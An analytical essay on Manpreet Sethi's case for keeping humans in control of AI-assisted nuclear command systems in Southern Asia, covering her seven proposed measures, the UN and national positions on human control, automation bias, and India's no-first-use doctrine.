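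India and China have military hotlines too, but no dialogue about nuclear weapons. Sethi says China is reluctant to start one because it doesn't recognise India as a nuclear weapon state and believes that crisis channels can encourage the other side to create a crisis.

### Who is driving the arms race?

Pakistani strategists often argue that India's new weapons are forcing Pakistan to respond. Khan, Masood and Saqib (2025), of the Centre for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, list hypersonic weapons, AI-led weapons, cyber capabilities and missile defence among the new risks to nuclear security. India is working on all four. In *Unmanned, Unchecked*, a brief for Pakistan's Jinnah Institute, Sultan (2025) blames the competition more than either country. Less than two months before the conflict, he warned that both sides were rapidly expanding their drone fleets without clear rules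 for using them.

*Why India, Not Pakistan, Is the More Likely Candidate for ICBM Development*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, presents Pakistan's build-up as a response to need. It argues that Pakistan cannot afford an intercontinental missile, and that the May conflict increased the pressure on it to expand its shorter-range arsenal and its space and cyber forces. Javed Alam, in the same collection as Sethi's account of the conflict, notes that the United States had accused Pakistan of developing long-range missiles and imposed sanctions on four Pakistani entities.

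After the conflict Pakistan created an Army Rocket Force, which Alam expects to carry conventional warheads. He thinks this shows that Pakistan's threat to use battlefield nuclear weapons was a bluff. If conventional rockets can do the same job, Pakistan has less reason to use nuclear weapons early, which would make a crisis safer. But Indian forces attacking the conventional launchers might also hit nuclear ones, especially if the two looked alike.

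The Pakistani argument is strongest on conventional forces, where India has the advantage. Neither side's account explains the whole arms race, because India is also responding to China. Even a purely defensive Indian response to China can give Pakistan a good reason to build more weapons.

### Military AI in the three countries

The best-documented uses of AI are in conventional forces and in systems that support nuclear ones. Saalman's SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), links AI to Chinese radars, early-warning platforms, H-6N bombers and the guidance of the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. In India, she finds signs of AI in the production of nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles and in a range of drones. The Indian evidence is of little help in judging AI's role in nuclear decisions, because using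 AI to manufacture a missile is very different from using it to choose a target. Much of her evidence comes from technical, media and industry reports because the governments disclose so little.

Sahar Khan compares India and Pakistan in APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*. India set up a Defence AI Council in 2019 and now has automated air-defence networks and AI-assisted surveillance. Pakistan's air force has AI research centres. In its Golden Eagle exercise, completed in February 2026, crewed aircraft operated alongside strike drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Khan writes that AI is not yet running nuclear launch systems in South Asia. She is more worried that an automated air-defence system will misread a radar signal or a swarm of drones, and that one side will retaliate before anyone has checked.

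### Applying Sethi's AI argument to the region

Sethi has said little about AI in Southern Asia. In 2020 she noted that its use in nuclear command could shorten response times, and proposed that the three states formalise their low alert levels. In her article on the film she wrote that AI makes it more important to ask whether nuclear command should be built for speed. Her general theory and regional writing together suggest several further conclusions, but these are inferences she has not drawn herself.

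Of the three countries, Pakistan would probably be the most afraid of losing its retaliatory forces. It has less territory than India or China in which to hide launchers, and it has no ballistic missile submarines. *Emerging Technologies and the Threat to South Asian Security*, an article in an Islamabad journal, already raises the concern that AI could allow strikes on hidden and mobile targets. If Pakistan believed India could do this, it might disperse its weapons early in a crisis or let field commanders fire them. India might insist that its surveillance was meant for China, but the same satellites and software could also search Pakistan.

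India has a milder version of this problem with China. In September 2025 it launched an Agni-P missile from a railway carriage. Moving missiles by rail should make them harder to find, but trains can only go where there is track, so software could limit the search to the railway network. Because that network is nearly 70,000 km long, watching all of it continuously would still be very difficult.

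AI-assisted warning would matter most in China, if Kantha is right about its move towards early-warning counterstrike. Sethi noted in 2022 that Chinese launch orders are believed to require human authentication, but the officer who authenticates an order can't correct a false warning that led to it. India has less need for speed because it has pledged no first use. According to Sethi, Pakistan is not believed to have a sophisticated early-warning system, so better AI alone would not let it launch on warning.

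The most immediate danger may come from conventional war, because Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons if it is losing one. If AI helped Indian forces find targets and advance faster, Pakistan's leaders could face a decision about nuclear use within hours instead of days, even if neither country had put AI into its nuclear forces.

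## What does Sethi want governments to do, and would it work?

Sethi ends her January 2026 brief by proposing seven measures to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. She accepts that armed forces will use more AI and that people will come to trust it more, so most of the measures limit how governments use it in nuclear systems. She gives each measure a line or two and doesn't say which of the dangers she has described it addresses, though for most of them this is easy to work out.

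### The seven measures

Sethi wants governments to "air gap" the launch command from early warning and decision support, leaving no electronic connection between them. Software that mistook a satellite launch for an attack could not then fire anything by itself, and a hacker inside the warning network would have no direct route to the weapons. But a person would still have to relay warnings, and someone who believed a false alarm would relay it too. An air gap would not have prevented the American false alarm of 1979, when a training tape made a simulated attack appear on operational warning screens.

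Sethi would limit AI to decision support and perhaps prohibit it from drawing up policy options in advance. Software that drafts the options could narrow a leader's choices before the leader sees them. For example, a president who receives three options, all of them strikes, may never think of a blockade.

Autonomous weapons should not deliver nuclear warheads. An uncrewed submarine that lost contact with its commanders could carry on with its mission. Cruise missiles also steer themselves, so a ban would need to define autonomous weapons by whether they may choose the target or the moment of attack.

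Sethi also wants people to be able to intervene at every stage and slow the process down. She proposes this to counter the shrinking time to decide, but armed forces that buy AI for its speed will be hard to persuade.

Sethi fears forged messages and stolen codes, so she wants governments to ban AI applications capable of maliciously manipulating data in NC3, and to ban cyberattacks on NC3 and on crisis communications. The ban on applications is too broad as she words it. It covers development as well as use, and a general-purpose model that writes good code may be capable of helping an intruder, whatever its developers intended.

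The proposed ban on cyberattacks has a regional precedent, since India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. But a country knows when someone has bombed its reactor, while a country that finds an intruder in its command network can't easily tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage. No nuclear power is likely to give up spying.

Finally, Sethi wants governments to keep secure electronic and human crisis channels open so that they can expose a forgery or explain an accident. She thinks these channels must be technically robust, always available and politically reliable because missiles can cross the region so quickly.

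Sethi also asks all nuclear-armed states to keep humans responsible for decision support and communications, as well as for the decision itself. This follows from her point that a leader with full authority may still depend on what a machine has selected. Unless someone is responsible for that selection, nobody has a strong reason to find out what the software leaves out. She doesn't say who should be responsible or what they would have to do. A government could make an officer certify each system and answer for its failures, or require one of the leader's advisers to look at the raw data.

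### Steps that nobody can check

Sethi concedes that none of this can "be verifiable". Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether the software in a command post ranks options for a leader or merely displays a map. Even if a government let inspectors read the code, it could install another version after they left. It probably wouldn't let them read it anyway, because a description of its command system would also help an attacker.

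She therefore appeals to governments' self-interest. No government gains by frightening a rival into using its nuclear weapons before it loses them, so each has a reason to take these steps on its own and be somewhat open about them. She would prefer agreements but thinks current tensions make them difficult.

APLN's *Group Statement* makes a similar case for national "fail-safe" reviews, in which each country strengthens its own safeguards against accidental or mistaken use without any negotiation, treaty or verification. In an August 2026 article, *Remember the nature of nuclear weapons while planning national nuclear arsenals*, Sethi urges countries to study what nuclear weapons would do to real places and to publicise the results, including through films. Each country can do this without waiting for others.

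Some of the seven measures serve a country's own interests more clearly than others. An air gap makes a country less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rivals do, but a hotline is useless unless the other side answers. A country that promises not to hack a rival's command system gives up an option it might want in a war. Sethi can answer that a rival who fears for its command system is more likely to fire early, so leaving that system alone also protects the country that makes the promise. This argument should persuade a government that only wants to deter, but not one that hopes to win by striking first.

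Steps that nobody can check also do little to reassure a rival. If India air-gapped its launch command, Pakistan would have only India's word for it. India would still be safer from its own mistakes, but Pakistan would have just as much reason to fear an AI-guided strike on its launchers. None of the seven measures restricts the use of AI to find an enemy's missiles, though this is the first danger Sethi describes. Governments would probably refuse such a restriction, because the same satellites and software are also used to find tanks and troops.

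### What governments have accepted

Since 2024 governments have endorsed human control in several texts, which differ in what they want humans to control.

| Text | Who accepted it | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint (September 2024) | 60 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France | The interface between AI and NC3 |
| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | The United States and China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
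| French and British policy | France and the United Kingdom | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| UN resolution 80/23 (December 2025) | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | NC3 as a whole, including systems that use AI |
| Indian statements (November 2025 and February 2026) | India | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The Seoul blueprint came out of an intergovernmental conference on responsible military AI, and China declined to endorse it. Of the nuclear powers' own formulas, the French and British one is closest to what Sethi wants, because "informing" a decision includes decision support. By contrast, a president could comply with the Biden–Xi statement and still read only a machine's recommendation before deciding.

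The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, isn't legally binding, but it is broader than anything the nuclear powers have accepted. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of NC3. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and rule out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also invites them to report on how they carry this out, and it put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

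Even so, no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The UN vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. India, Pakistan and China abstained.

*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, gives some of their reasons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first.

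Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored dangers outside NC3 and differences in how countries run these systems and how much they disclose. The complaint about scope is reasonable, because AI in conventional forces could push Pakistan towards nuclear use even if no nuclear system used AI. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, has told the Security Council that AI applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited", according to Dawn.

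India (2025) said after the committee vote that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it also said that states don't yet share an understanding of some of the concepts, that AI could improve NC3, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated the sentence about human decisions at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026.

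In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) attributes the abstention to India's concern for the security of nuclear states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ballawar once worked for India's foreign ministry and may be right, but India's explanation of this vote doesn't mention the treaty.

India's position is narrower than Sethi's because it allows AI in decision support and expects some benefit from it. In June 2026 its ambassador Charanjeet Singh went further at a UN meeting in Geneva. According to NDTV, he said that human judgement must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle" and that responsibility for the use of force cannot pass to machines. He was speaking about military AI in general, but applying the same rule to NC3 would bring India close to what Sethi wants.

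For now, India gives up little by keeping its promise. In ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat see little sign that India will automate NC3 in the short to medium term, because politicians keep firm control of the weapons. They also describe its military AI industry as "nascent". But they warn India against "doctrinal rigidity" as other countries adopt AI.

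### Does it help to keep a human in the loop?

Keeping a human in the loop means a system can't act without a person's decision, but this requirement is loose. The UN resolution doesn't define human control, and RSIS lists how to define it among the questions still to settle. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text overlooked what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

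At least three arrangements would fit the promise that humans decide. A leader might spend an hour with advisers who have checked the evidence, or have four minutes to decide, with a computer recommending retaliation. Or a leader might order, perhaps years in advance, that missiles be launched if software detects an attack. Sethi's measures are more useful than that promise because her air gap would rule out the automatic launch, and giving people room to slow the process would make the four-minute decision less likely.

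People also defer to machines, as the experiments on automation bias showed. RSIS adds that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a person's, so operators under pressure may rely on it too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system produces 100 false alarms. An operator who always checks other evidence might catch 90 of them. An operator who accepts four out of five alarms without checking, and checks the rest properly, would catch 18. Both are humans in the loop, but the second lets through 82 false alarms and the first only 10.

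If governments prohibited AI from proposing options, as Sethi suggests, people would have fewer recommendations to defer to, but they would still depend on AI to select the evidence they see. A separate source of information, such as a sensor that feeds a different system, would help more than a second officer looking at the same screen.

### The case for waiting

Sethi addresses the time pressure directly in her argument for no first use, which she made in a January 2026 essay for the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies on Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*. In the film, American forces detect a single missile heading for Chicago and have about 18 minutes to respond. Nobody knows who fired it, and two interceptors fail to stop it. Military commanders urge the president to destroy his enemies' command centres, silos and bombers before they can launch more. He must choose between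 "surrender", which means not responding at once, and "suicide", which means retaliating and preparing for a counterattack. Sethi reads him as leaning towards waiting.

She argues that India has already eased this burden for its prime minister by promising to respond only after a nuclear attack. She also uses the film to answer critics who call no first use passive. If even a president whose doctrine allows first use might prefer to wait when he doesn't know who attacked, waiting can be prudent. The film is weak evidence of what a real president would do, since a screenwriter made the choice, but any government that plans to launch on warning could face the same dilemma.

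Better warning software would not remove it. If a real attack came once in 100,000 days, and a warning system never missed an attack but gave a false alarm once in 1,000 days, there would be 100 false alarms for every real attack. A leader who always fired on warning would be wrong about 99 times out of 100. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would still be ten for every real attack. A leader who waited for an explosion would not start a war over a false alarm. These numbers are invented, and in a crisis a real attack would be more likely, but people would also be readier to believe a false alarm.

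One such alarm came in 1960, when American warning systems mistook the moon rising over Norway for a massive Soviet missile attack. *Nuclear First Use* (2019), a critique from India's Takshashila Institution, recounts the incident. It accepts that false alarms can also occur between countries that have both renounced first use, but argues that first-use doctrines make them more common and more dangerous.

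No first use also makes some of the seven measures easier to adopt, though Sethi doesn't draw this connection. An air gap and extra human checks add minutes of delay, which a state that plans to wait can accept.

She has supported no first use for much longer than she has written about AI. APLN lists her May 2021 article on whether the United States might adopt that policy, and her August 2024 article on why India's doctrine remained relevant 25 years after its first draft.

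The United States has not adopted the policy. In August 2026, Sethi responded to reports that the Pentagon planned to focus again on short-range nuclear weapons for regional wars. She quoted the historian Lawrence Freedman, who wrote that "it takes two to keep a war limited", and added that no Cold War wargame that began with tactical nuclear weapons ended at that level. Her claim about the wargames is sweeping, but Freedman's point doesn't depend on it.

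### Objections to no first use

A government can abandon a no-first-use pledge in a crisis, and nobody can check beforehand whether it will. In 2017 the political scientist Vipin Narang argued in South Asian Voices that India might be considering a disarming strike on Pakistan despite its pledge. He reasoned that the forces India needs to retaliate against China could also let it attempt a "splendid first strike" on Pakistan, which is weaker.

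Sethi relies more on secure retaliation here than on promises of no first use. She argues that nuclear weapons can't achieve a political objective if the enemy can retaliate, so a state that broke its pledge would gain nothing. The pledge still affects what a government does in peacetime, even if this argument makes it look almost unnecessary. A country that doesn't plan to strike first has less need to keep missiles on alert or build its command system for speed. Rivals can see some of this, but Pakistan can also see India's multiple-warhead missiles, which Sethi herself counts among the requirements for a first strike.

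Indian politicians have cast doubt on the pledge too. According to Open's *India's Nuclear Doctrine*, the BJP promised in its 2014 manifesto to review the doctrine. After militants attacked an army base in 2016, Manohar Parrikar, then defence minister, asked why he should bind himself, though he presented this as his own thinking. Rajnath Singh, a later defence minister, said in 2019 that future policy would depend on circumstances. The government has still kept the pledge, and India (2025) restated it at the UN on 30 October 2025. Sethi responds to calls for revision by arguing that the doctrine's principles are sound, but remarks like these give Pakistan another reason not to believe the pledge.

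Pakistan rejects no first use for itself because it relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's stronger conventional forces. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood also stresses how differently the two countries see these weapons. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), he thinks nuclear weapons will restrain both sides from all-out war, but he can't rule out a terrorist attack that leads to Indian retaliation and then escalation.

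Sethi's argument doesn't require Pakistan to agree, since the pledge gives India's prime minister more time whatever Pakistan's doctrine is. But the pledge doesn't help a Pakistani leader who is losing a conventional war. And if Pakistan used one small nuclear weapon against Indian troops, India's promised massive retaliation could lead to nuclear attacks on Indian cities. Sethi recalls that many strategists doubted the American threat of massive retaliation in 1954 because it applied to conventional attacks. India's threat is easier to believe because it applies to a nuclear attack, but an Indian prime minister might still hesitate to carry it out over a single battlefield weapon.

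AI also makes no first use harder to sustain, because a country can safely wait to be attacked only if its weapons would survive. Sethi agrees that the policy depends on a secure second-strike capability, but she argues that no attacker can be certain of destroying everything. A frightened government might still want to give up the pledge long before its forces were really in danger.

India would have few better choices against Pakistan. Missile flight times are so short that NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, thinks a warning is extremely unlikely to reach the prime minister before the missile lands. Faster software might save a minute or two, but India could hardly count on launching in time. India could try to strike first, and NTI thinks it may feel compelled to do so before Pakistan disperses its missiles. But the threat of a first strike would give Pakistan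 more reason to disperse them early.

The remaining choice is to make India's own forces harder to find, as Sethi has long recommended. Decoys and frequent movement would do this without threatening Pakistan. More missile submarines would also help, but they would add missiles to India's arsenal, which Pakistan would take into account.
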